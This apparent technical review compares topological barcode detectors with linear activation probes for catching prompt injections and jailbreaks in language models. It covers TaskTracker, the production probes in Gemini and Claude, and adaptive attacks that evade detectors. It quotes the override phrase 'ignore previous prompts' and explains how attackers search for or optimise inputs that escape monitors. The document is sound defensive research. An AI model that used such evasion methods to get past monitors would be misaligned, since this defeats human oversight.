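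Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data that define "normal" cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Developers can therefore correct a known gap in that data with few examples. But 7.6% is still far above the 1% target, and someone must first notice each kind of harmless input that the detector wrongly flags. None of the seven failure sets tested whether the detector still catches harmful conversations in Swahili, so the recall figure doesn't cover them.

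## Comparison with linear probes on fixed attacks

A linear probe learns from examples of both normal and adversarial inputs, so it can ignore changes that don't help to tell them apart, whereas a detector trained only on normal data has to treat anything unfamiliar as suspect. Fay and colleagues report that barcodes separate clean from poisoned prompts at least as well as linear classifiers. Their data come from TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi and colleagues built to train linear probes.

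### How TaskTracker works

TaskTracker looks for what Abdelnabi and colleagues call task drift, in which a model takes on instructions from a text that it was only supposed to process. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the user's request alone and record the last token's activation, h₀.
2. Run it on the request together with the retrieved text and record the last token's activation, h₁.
3. Subtract to get the activation delta, Δ = h₁ − h₀.
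4. Compute the probe's score, w · Δ + b, and flag the text if the score is above a threshold.

Suppose activations have two entries and h₀ = (3, 1). A clean document moves the activation to (4, 1.5), so Δ = (1, 0.5). A poisoned one moves it to (3.5, 4), so Δ = (0.5, 3). With w = (0, 1) and b = −2, the clean document scores −1.5 and the poisoned one scores 1.

The subtraction removes much of the effect of the user's own request. For example, a request for a translation affects both activations, but an injected task affects only the second.

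For training, Abdelnabi and colleagues inserted harmless tasks, such as trivia questions and everyday instructions, into paragraphs from SQuAD. The test examples contain programming tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks, often after a phrase such as "ignore previous prompts". Training the probe therefore requires labelled examples of injected instructions, but these don't have to be malicious.

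The table gives the AUROC of probes on these unseen attacks, with layers counted from 1.

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.738 | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.616 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| 16 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.989 |
| 24 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

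In Llama 3 70B, the AUROC reached 0.994 at layers 16 and 32 but fell to 0.933 at the last layer. A probe trained on 5% of the data, about 40,000 examples, still reached 0.9986.

A harder test on Phi-3-mini measured whether the probe can distinguish an instruction from a question that belongs to the text. The poisoned paragraphs contained an instruction to answer a second question. The clean ones contained the same question as ordinary prose, along the lines of "you may be wondering what the capital of France is". The probe's AUROC was only 0.62 at layer 1 and 0.58 at layer 8, but at least 0.989 from layer 16 onwards. Deeper layers seem to encode whether a question is addressed to the model. However, every injected question followed the same polite command, so the probe may have detected that wording instead.

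The probe's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a private Microsoft collection of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, other languages and subtler injections. Prompt Shields, a commercial classifier trained on similar data, scored 0.959. Retraining the probe on that kind of data raised its AUROC to 0.989.

Harmless documents can also contain instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral to summarise real chatbot conversations, which are full of users' requests. They used a second detector, which measures a learned distance between h₀ and h₁. The average distance was 1.15 for the conversations, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean text and 1.57 for poisoned text. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the conversation, which they take as a sign that the detector responds to what the model treats as an instruction. Without such a warning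 in the prompt, the detector would probably raise false alarms on chat logs.

The distances were also similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task. TaskTracker detects that an instruction has reached the model, which is easier than predicting whether the attack will succeed.

### The published comparison with barcodes

Fay and colleagues trained several linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral 7B and compared their accuracy with that of the barcode method. The support vector machine in the table looks for the linear boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The autoencoder is a network that first compresses each activation to 128 numbers.

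| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Logistic regression after autoencoder | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.623 | 1.000 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 1.000 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They conclude that barcodes generally do better, especially in early layers. But from layer 8 onwards, every linear classifier on raw activations scores at least 0.995. At layer 1, logistic regression scores 0.87, while linear discriminant analysis, which also fits a flat boundary, scores 0.995. A flat boundary can therefore separate the classes almost perfectly at that layer, and logistic regression failed to find a good one.

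The remaining gap at layer 1 is small. All the linear scores are multiples of 1/400, which suggests that the test set had 400 activations and that linear discriminant analysis misclassified two of them. The barcode classifier's test set was 30% of 128 clouds, or about 38. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 38 independent examples could still have an error rate of nearly 8%, so the two scores don't show which method is more accurate.

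The classifiers also had different amounts of data. The clouds came from the full pools of 62,268 activations, while the linear classifiers used 2,000.

TaskTracker's results suggest that much of the separation at layer 1 may also reflect the source of the text. Its probe has an AUROC of only 0.70 at that layer of Mistral, although linear discriminant analysis is 99.5% accurate there. Abdelnabi and colleagues used activation deltas, trained on matched paragraphs and tested on new attacks. Fay and colleagues instead trained and tested on the same two pools, whose clean and poisoned passages come largely from different sources. The barcode method used those pools too, so its scores at layer 1 may have the same problem.

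### One input against 4,096

The larger problem is that a linear classifier labels one activation at a time, while the barcode classifier labels a cloud of 4,096 activations that are either all clean or all poisoned.

Suppose the two classes differ by d standard deviations along some direction and both are normally distributed with the same spread. The best threshold is halfway between their means. If we average n independent inputs from one class, the standard deviation of the average is √n times smaller, and the accuracy becomes

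accuracy = Φ(d√n / 2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed value is less than z standard deviations above its mean. For d = 0.5, this gives:

| Inputs averaged | Gap in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 4,096 | 32 | Indistinguishable from 100% |

The weakest linear result in the comparison is an accuracy of 0.623, at layer 8 after the autoencoder. Under the same assumptions, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.62 standard deviations. Averaging that classifier's scores over 4,096 inputs would widen the gap to 40 standard deviations, so even this classifier should label whole clouds perfectly without using topology.

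Persistent homology does more than take an average, but its most important statistic here, the mean 0-bar death, is an average over 4,095 tree edges, so it benefits from a large cloud much as simple averaging does.

The advantage of averaging shrinks quickly when most inputs in a batch are clean. If a fraction f of the batch is adversarial, the gap of 32 standard deviations falls to about 32f. That is 3.2 if 10% of the inputs are attacks. If 1% are, the gap is 0.32 and accuracy is 56%. At one attack in 10,000 inputs, the gap is 0.003 standard deviations. A probe that scores each input separately doesn't lose accuracy this way.

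### Cost, labels, transfer and explanation

For activations of length 4,096, a probe on one layer needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. The barcode method takes 37 seconds per cloud on an A100, or about 9 milliseconds per input, and the operator must first collect 4,096 inputs. TaskTracker needs some computation beyond the probe itself because it runs a second, shorter forward pass on the user's request alone.

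The barcode method, as tested, requires no less labelling than a linear probe. Its logistic regression needs clouds labelled clean or poisoned, and someone must sort the individual inputs before making those clouds. Fay and colleagues did not test a version fitted only to normal activations.

Barcodes could transfer between models better than linear probes do. The direction w that a probe learns in one model usually means nothing in another, because the two models can represent the same information in different coordinates. Rotating the activation space doesn't change a barcode, though differences in scale between models would.

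Nobody has shown that this advantage exists in practice. Fay and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, and some parts of topological compression change direction between models. A direct test would be to rescale the clouds, train one classifier on five of the models and use it to classify clouds from the sixth. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test how well a probe transfers between fine-tuned versions of a model. They suggest running the detector on a separate model that stays fixed while the main one changes.

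In response to comparisons based on accuracy, Fay and colleagues agree that linear probes separate the classes well, but argue that probes do not explain how the two sets of activations differ geometrically. They describe accuracy as a means of explaining this difference, because it lets them ask which barcode statistics drive the classifier's decisions.

This is a reasonable defence of the research, but not an argument for using barcodes as detectors. "The poisoned cloud is more spread out and has fewer loops" is informative in a way that a list of 4,096 weights is not. But it only describes a difference between two pools, and would be just as true if the source or variety of the text caused that difference. Fay and colleagues also do not try to interpret individual loops. The probe's success is no better understood, since Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their activations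 reflect the meaning of a task or structural features of the prompt.

### Probes that learn the dataset

Probes often score highly only when they are tested on prompts from the same collections as their training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% in such tests. On data from other sources, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, in some cases to almost zero. If a test set contains only attacks, accuracy can be this low because all of them scored just below a badly placed threshold, even if the activations contain useful information. An operator who relied on that threshold would still miss them all.

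*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which included jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. It compared the usual test, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out.

| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
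|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These AUROCs pool scores from many separately trained probes, so part of the drop could come from differences in the scale of those scores. But the results for individual datasets are also uneven. On Llama, at the default threshold, the probe caught 99% of one set of injections against AI agents but only 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and it flagged 17% of ordinary business emails. The equivalent probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the agent injections.

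One likely reason is that many datasets contain only one class. Six of Fomin's contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so in those eleven the dataset alone determines a prompt's label. A classifier trained on Llama's activations identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time. However, the gap also appears in datasets that contain both classes. It averages 12.5 percentage points of accuracy there, after Fomin excludes one dataset that is almost entirely malicious.

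Fomin also looked for the features responsible, using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a long list of mostly inactive features that people can more easily interpret. For each feature j, the retention score is

r_j = minᵢ (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

where w_j is the feature's weight in the probe. A value near 1 means that the weight stays much the same whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0, or below it, means that the feature's usefulness depends on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had low retention in Llama. But removing these 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap.

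Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify datasets, did little to fix the problem, changing average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. On Llama, a small neural network, which is more flexible than the linear probe, reached an AUROC of only 0.841, compared with the probe's 0.912.

Fomin's study also compares a probe with a geometric detector more fairly, because both classify single prompts under the same test. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than logistic regression, and the difference was largest on indirect injections. This result covers only one distance measure, but it gives no reason to expect geometric detectors to avoid the probe's problems with new data.

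TaskTracker does better here than most probes, but it still has weaknesses. Fomin criticises its evaluation for holding out types of attack while training and testing within the same datasets. That seems too harsh, because the test set also contains HotpotQA passages and injected tasks from collections not used in training. But the same researchers built all the examples in the same way, by inserting a complete task into a question-answering passage. The fall to 0.934 on the private collection is probably a better guide to how the probe would perform elsewhere.

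Changing the prompt can recover some of the loss. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the input, then read the activation at the end of the instruction. The system discards the instruction before the model replies, so the reply doesn't change. In leave-one-dataset-out tests, asking for "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B and 0.6 on Qwen 3.5 9B.

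Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well as naming the real classes, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking for any classification. Naming the real classes helped mainly at a false positive rate of 1%, so David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness itself.

Probes can be the better choice despite these failures. In Fomin's tests on held-out datasets, a probe with a 3.7% false positive rate caught 53% of indirect injections, while Llama Guard caught 27% with a 3.0% false positive rate. Llama Guard did much better on plain harmful requests, catching 97% against the probe's 65%.

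### Probes in deployed safeguards

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes on real traffic, and their accounts show that a working system can differ greatly from a single linear score.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe averages a linear score across all tokens. It missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 70% of known jailbreaks.

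The probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across tokens. If 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be with no attack. Averaging over a large batch hides a few adversarial inputs in the same way.

Taking the maximum of a moving average helps a linear probe catch long attacks but creates false alarms. Such a probe missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but flagged 14% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, while flagging 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several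 turns.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Sending the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. These findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also combines a probe with a language model. The probe computes a linear score from all layers at every token. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, so training averages the scores over 16 tokens and gives most weight to the passages that look most harmful. The probe missed about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar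 miss rate and flagged fewer harmless scientific requests, but it takes much more compute.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it found suspicious, it would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges as the combined system flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation. An earlier post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reported that a classifier that reused the model's activations and added one layer of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% overhead.

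Probes have since spread to other kinds of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was using them to flag cyber misuse of Claude in real time. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes probes for three categories, from clearly prohibited work such as building computer worms to common security tasks that are occasionally harmful. Anthropic did not use the probes to block anything in that limited release, because the users were vetted partners who needed the model for security work.

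Accuracy is still a problem because defensive and offensive security requests look alike. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also lists the difficulty of locating the harmful part of a long exchange and of building probes into the software that runs the model. It replaces the linear score with a small recurrent network that reads the activations in order and keeps a running memory. A topological detector therefore has to compete with these stronger probes as well as with logistic regression on the last token.

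### What an equal comparison would require

Barcodes and linear probes should classify the same unit, either a single input or a batch. For single inputs, a barcode from one prompt's token cloud could be compared with a probe that reads the same tokens at the same layer. The same test could include Fay and colleagues' neuron-level barcodes. For batches, the natural baseline is the mean and spread of the probe's scores over the same inputs, along with simple measures of the cloud's spread. The test should include batches with realistic shares of attacks, such as 1% and 0.1%, as well as unmixed batches.

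TaskTracker's training set would suit the batch test. Its 418,110 matched pairs are enough for 102 clouds of 4,096 activations per class without reusing any activation, but 102 clouds are too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. Clouds of 100 activations, which were enough for perfect classification in Mistral's later layers, would give about 4,180 clouds per class. The experimenter should assign each passage to training or testing before drawing any clouds, so that its clean and poisoned versions stay in the same split.

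The main test should use datasets that neither method saw in training. Its harmless inputs should match the attacks in length and format, and should include texts that contain legitimate instructions, such as chat logs and manuals. Both methods should get the same number of labelled examples and have their thresholds set without access to the test data. Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% would be more informative than accuracy, and the results should include the computation and latency per input.

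A last test would add the barcode statistics to the probe's score and measure whether recall rises. Even if a topological score did worse than the probe, it could be worth computing if it caught attacks that the probe missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a similar benefit from combining a probe with a language-model classifier. Their scores were less correlated than the scores of two language-model classifiers, and the pair worked better than the two classifiers combined.

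## Attackers who adapt to the detector

Even a well-matched comparison on fixed attacks measures how often a detector catches inputs not designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker can discard the inputs the detector catches and use one it misses.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the prompts in a fixed collection, and an attacker can write new variants that each have a 1% chance of escaping. If the variants are independent, an attacker who can tell which ones escape has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 100 tries, and a more than 99% chance in 500. Variants of the same prompt are rarely independent, so the search may take longer. But an attacker who can compute the detector's score can use it to guide the search instead of trying variants at random.

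Recall on a fixed collection of inputs is an average, but security against an informed attacker depends on the worst case, which is whether the attacker can find any harmful input that still scores as normal. Activation monitors on language models, including linear probes and density-based detectors, can lose most of their recall when an attacker targets them, which is why Derya and Sunar tested their own detector against adaptive attacks.

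### What a sound evaluation reports

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain how to test a defence. Researchers must first state what the attacker knows (the model's weights, the detector, its training data) and how much of the input the attacker may change. They must finish the detector before designing the attack. If they then change the detector to block that attack, they must design another one.

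Evaluations should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the defence more robust. By this standard, the important result for RTV, Derya and Sunar's detector, is the informed attacker's 7% success rate, not the extra computation the attack needed.

The main result should be the share of attempts that both do harm and escape detection. Reporting the two rates separately can mislead, because an input that scores as normal may no longer work as an attack. If the researchers try several attacks, an input should count as vulnerable when any of them succeeds, because two attacks that each work on half the images could together work on all of them.

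A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attacker searched competently. Athalye and colleagues list several ways to check this. With no limit on the size of the change, an attack on an image classifier should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole image. Raising the limit should never make attacks less successful, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. If the results fail any of these checks, the search is probably stuck.

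The same paper examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients were missing or misleading. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

An evaluation of a detector also needs to report the false positive rate at a threshold chosen before the attack. For a batch-level detector, it needs to report the share of the batch that the attacker controls, because hiding one adversarial input among 4,096 is much easier than hiding all 4,096.

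### The 2018 evaluation of LID

Ma and colleagues tested their own LID detector against an attack that had access to the LID score and was designed to lower it. The attack never succeeded, and they took this as a sign that LID is hard to evade.

Athalye and colleagues attributed the attack's failure to how it searched for adversarial inputs. An image's nearest neighbours change as the attack perturbs it, so a gradient computed for its current neighbours can point in the wrong direction. The attack also had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so its 0% success rate was a warning sign that the search was faulty.

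Their own evaluation used an attacker who had full access to the CIFAR-10 classifier but ignored the detector. The attacker changed each colour value by at most 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier mislabelled the resulting images with high confidence, and its accuracy fell to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of the adversarial images and 2% of the unmodified ones, which is barely better than flagging images at random.

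The paper's summary table gives a classifier accuracy of 5% at a limit of 0.031. A looser limit should help the attacker, so the two figures probably come from different runs, but the classifier got almost every image wrong either way.

The attacker never used the LID score, so this was not strictly an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could do at least as well, which makes the result worse for the detector. Athalye and colleagues question whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial images or a by-product of certain attacks. They also report that Ma and colleagues intended LID only as a way to study adversarial images, not as a defence.

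The later attacks on CLIP by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues did use the LID score. On one version of CLIP, the detector then usually scored the adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Theory also gives a reason to doubt very good detection results on images. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that one can build a robust classifier from any robust detector.

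In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so it is robust at distance ε only if it gives the correct label for every image within ε of x. Tramèr shows that a detector that is robust at distance ε on some share of images can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share.

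The classifier handles a possibly perturbed image x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The detector accepts x, and x is within ε/2 of x̂, so the search in step 2 always has something to find. It may find a different image x′, but the triangle inequality gives

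d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector is robust at distance ε, so any label it gives x′ is correct. For example, a detector that is robust to all changes of up to 8 colour levels can be turned into a classifier that is robust to all changes of up to 4. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is too slow to run in practice because step 2 searches a vast number of images, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than computation, so even a very slow classifier with record robustness would be a breakthrough. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did.

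Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For each one, the implied robust accuracy is at least

1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error on clean images)

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. The LID detector's results on MNIST imply a robust accuracy of at least 99%, while the best known classifier reached 72% at the same distance. For a detector based on Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10, the figures were 81% and 59%.

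These implied accuracies are valid only if the detectors work as well against every attack as they did against the fixed attacks used to test them. Few detectors can be such a breakthrough by accident, so stronger attacks would probably defeat most of them. Athalye and colleagues had already shown that a stronger attack defeats LID.

Adaptive tests can fail the check too. One detector on the list reported good results on MNIST against informed attackers who could make changes of size 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so the attackers could have replaced one digit with another. The attack in that test must have been far from the strongest possible.

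Tramèr also proved a converse: a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. Ignoring computation time, letting a model reject inputs therefore at most about doubles the distance at which it can be robust. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4 colour levels, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

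The theorem is much less informative about language models. Its proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that even the usual measure of an adversarial patch on an image does not. Text does have suitable distances, such as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one prompt into another. But changing a single word can make a harmful request harmless, so the correct label is not constant even over short distances. Jailbreaks can add hundreds of words, and a distance large enough to cover them would also cover many unrelated prompts. The theorem would still be true for such a distance, but its assumption of a robust detector could hardly ever be met. It therefore gives no reason to think that detecting jailbreaks is easy or hard.

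### LLMail-Inject and the barcode signature

Fay and colleagues present the appendix on LLMail-Inject as a test of robustness to adaptive attacks. LLMail-Inject is a collection of emails from a public competition in which entrants tried to get injected instructions past four defences, used separately and all together. One of the defences was TaskTracker, and none used barcodes.

The test therefore measures whether attacks aimed at other defences also evade the barcode method. It is useful, but much weaker than a test against an attacker who knows about the barcodes.

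LLMail-Inject has no matching clean emails, so Fay and colleagues had Phi-3-medium generate 100 and checked them by hand. They ran the clean and attack emails through Mistral 7B and computed barcodes from last-token activations at layer 16 only.

| Statistic | Clean | Attack | Change that topological compression predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of 0-bars | 64 | 50 | None |
| Mean 0-bar death | 55.4 | 51.7 | Rise |
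| Median 0-bar death | 56.1 | 58.9 | Rise |
| Number of 1-bars | 12 | 4 | Fall |
| Median 1-bar birth | 69.4 | 84.9 | Rise |
| Median 1-bar death | 71.6 | 86.2 | Rise |

The 0-bar counts in the first row, 64 and 50, suggest that the two clouds had different sizes, since each distinct point gives one 0-bar. Neither count is close to 100, so the clean cloud either left out some of the generated emails or contained many identical activations.

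A smaller cloud has fewer chances to form loops. If the number of loops grows in proportion to the number of pairs of points, a clean cloud cut from 64 points to 50 would have about 7 loops on average instead of 12. If loops also form independently, such a cloud would have 4 or fewer about 15% of the time. The fall from 12 to 4 could therefore come from cloud size and chance alone. Drawing equal numbers of clean and attack activations many times would show whether it does.

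The mean 0-bar death, the most important statistic in the main experiment, moved in the wrong direction. A higher mean had indicated poisoned inputs, but here the attack cloud had the lower mean, so a classifier that relied on it would tend to mistake the attack cloud for the clean one. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few components in the attack cloud that merge at very small scales, and they prefer the median because such outliers affect it less. The explanation is plausible, since competition entrants probably submitted many nearly identical emails. But the original signature was a rise in the mean, and they chose the median after seeing the data, which makes the agreement with the main experiment less convincing.

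The loops do not seem to last longer either, although topological compression predicts that they should. The gap between the median birth and the median death shrinks from 2.2 to 1.3, which suggests shorter lifetimes, though this gap is not the same as the median lifetime.

The later birth of the loops is harder to attribute to cloud size. In 40 dimensions, which is typical of activation clouds, removing a fifth of the points increases the spacing between them by less than 1%, while the median birth rose by 22%. However, the attack cloud's median comes from only four loops. The clean emails came from a single language model and the attack emails from many people, so the attack emails were probably more varied, which alone could spread out their activations.

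The appendix compares one clean cloud with one attack cloud and finds that they differ on some statistics, but it reports no recall, false positive rate or accuracy. It does not establish that the signature survives attacks on TaskTracker, and it gives no evidence about attacks on the barcode method itself.

### Does geometry constrain an attacker more than a probe does?

To evade a linear probe, an attacker only has to keep w · h + b below the threshold, where h is the activation vector. If h has 4,096 dimensions, it can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. A geometric detector can constrain activations at many layers at once, or the distances between many points, which could leave an attacker fewer ways to change the activations without being detected.

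The best evidence for this argument comes from MTK, a detector that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. To check a new prompt, MTK takes its last-token activation at each layer and ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by their distance from it, nearest first. It then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. This average stays low across layers if the new prompt stays close to harmless ones. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts flags unusual sequences of these averages.

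On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 95% of fixed attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Against an attacker with full access to the model and the detector, it still caught 76% on Llama 2 7B and 85% on Vicuna 7B, at similar false positive rates.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the attacks on Llama 2 both succeeded and escaped detection. They multiplied the share that succeeded (72%) by the share that MTK missed (24%), which assumes that success and detection are independent. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

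The more serious problem is that the paper scores each version of the attack separately. Of the 27 versions tried on Llama 2, the best succeeded undetected 19% of the time, by the paper's estimate. An attacker who knows the detector can try all 27 on the same request and keep whichever works. If the other versions succeeded only on requests where the best one did, the combined rate would still be 19%, but if the versions succeeded independently, it would be about 90%. We can't tell from the published averages which is closer to the truth.

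MTK's ranks also have no usable gradient, so the attacker had to optimise a substitute for the detector's score. Ma and colleagues' attack on LID failed for a related reason, and MTK may likewise have appeared robust because the attacker's search was weak.

Adding conditions does not by itself make a detector robust. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested SaP, a detector that draws a polytope (a region with many flat sides) around safe activations and flags anything outside it. SaP caught 73% of fixed attacks on Llama 2 but none of the adaptive ones on either model. They explain that an activation can satisfy all the polytope's conditions and still vary in many directions, because the space has thousands of dimensions.

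Derya and Sunar also reject the idea that more dimensions make a detector harder to evade. They expect RTV to be robust because a jailbreak must weaken the model's refusal signal to succeed but keep that signal looking normal to escape detection. If that is right, the attacker's two goals conflict, and robustness depends on whether the detector measures something the attack must change to succeed. A linear probe could in principle do this too.

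For barcodes, the closest thing to an argument that a successful attack must leave a detectable trace is Goibert and colleagues' hypothesis that adversarial signals have to travel along barely trained connections. One of their experiments gives it some support. They attacked networks trained to resist adversarial images, where the usual attacks succeed less often and those that do succeed are unusual. The barcode detector performed almost as well as on ordinary networks, while LID and Mahalanobis distance got worse. But the attacker did not try to evade the detector, so it remains unclear whether an attack could avoid those connections. Fay and colleagues give no reason why a successful injection must spread out the activation cloud.

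When a detector scores a whole batch, its dependence on distances between points gives less protection than it might seem to. An attacker who controls one input in a batch of 4,096 cannot move the others, so they have little control over the cloud's shape, but they also have little need for it because one input barely changes the average statistics. The constraint is serious only for an attacker who supplies much of the batch. With a single-input detector, the attacker's input determines the whole barcode.

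A barcode discards information, such as which neurons are active, so an attacker has more ways to match a normal barcode than to match normal activations.

The stability theorem is also of limited help to a defender, because it implies that an attack that keeps every activation close to a normal one must keep the barcode close to normal. Goibert and colleagues describe barcodes as robust to random noise but sensitive to adversarial noise, and illustrate this with a noisy circle in which one badly placed point creates an abnormal bar. But the theorem's bound depends only on how far the points move, whether the noise is random or adversarial, so a single point can change a barcode noticeably only if it moves a long way.

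Barcodes are not especially hard to optimise either. Each end of a bar is the distance between two particular points, so it has a gradient except where distances tie, even though computing the barcode involves sorting distances and pairing up events. Vu and colleagues use these gradients in their detector. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) uses the fact that the distance between two barcodes is differentiable, and *Topo-ADV* (2026) builds persistent homology into an attack on classifiers of 3D shapes. Neither paper studies language model activations, but they make it risky to assume that an attacker could not optimise a barcode.

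### No direct test of a topological detector

A search found no tests of persistent-homology detectors against attackers who knew about them. Goibert and colleagues came closest, testing their detector against standard attacks, adversarial images made on another network, and an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. The detector still did well, and they conclude that it does not depend on misleading gradients. But these attacks targeted only the classifier, so the results do not show how hard it would be to optimise the detector's own score.

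The table compares results for attackers who know about the detector and attackers who don't. The figures for MTK and SaP come from the same study and are roughly comparable, although each detector faced its own version of the adaptive attack. The other rows differ in model, data and attacker effort, so they can't be used to rank the detectors.

| Detector | Attacker who did not target the detector | Attacker who knew the detector |
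|---|---|---|
| Barcodes of activation clouds (Fay and colleagues) | All unmixed batches classified correctly; no detection score on LLMail-Inject | No test found |
| Barcodes of image embeddings (Vu and colleagues) | Up to 100% of adversarial sets flagged, with 5% false alarms | No test found |
| Subgraphs of activation graphs (Gebhart and Schrater) | Accuracy of 98.4% on MNIST | No test found |
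| Barcodes of activation graphs (Goibert and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.87 on house numbers | No test found |
| LID in an image classifier (Athalye and colleagues) | 3% of adversarial images flagged, and 2% of clean ones | No reliable test: Ma and colleagues' search failed |
| LID on two versions of CLIP (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues) | AUROC of 0.98 and 0.99 | AUROC of 0.84 and 0.32 |
| MTK (Zhang and colleagues) | 95% of attacks caught on Llama 2 | 76% caught on Llama 2, 85% on Vicuna |
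| SaP (Zhang and colleagues) | 73% of attacks caught on Llama 2 | None caught on either model |
| RTV (Derya and Sunar) | All 164 jailbreaks aimed at JBShield caught | Best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts |
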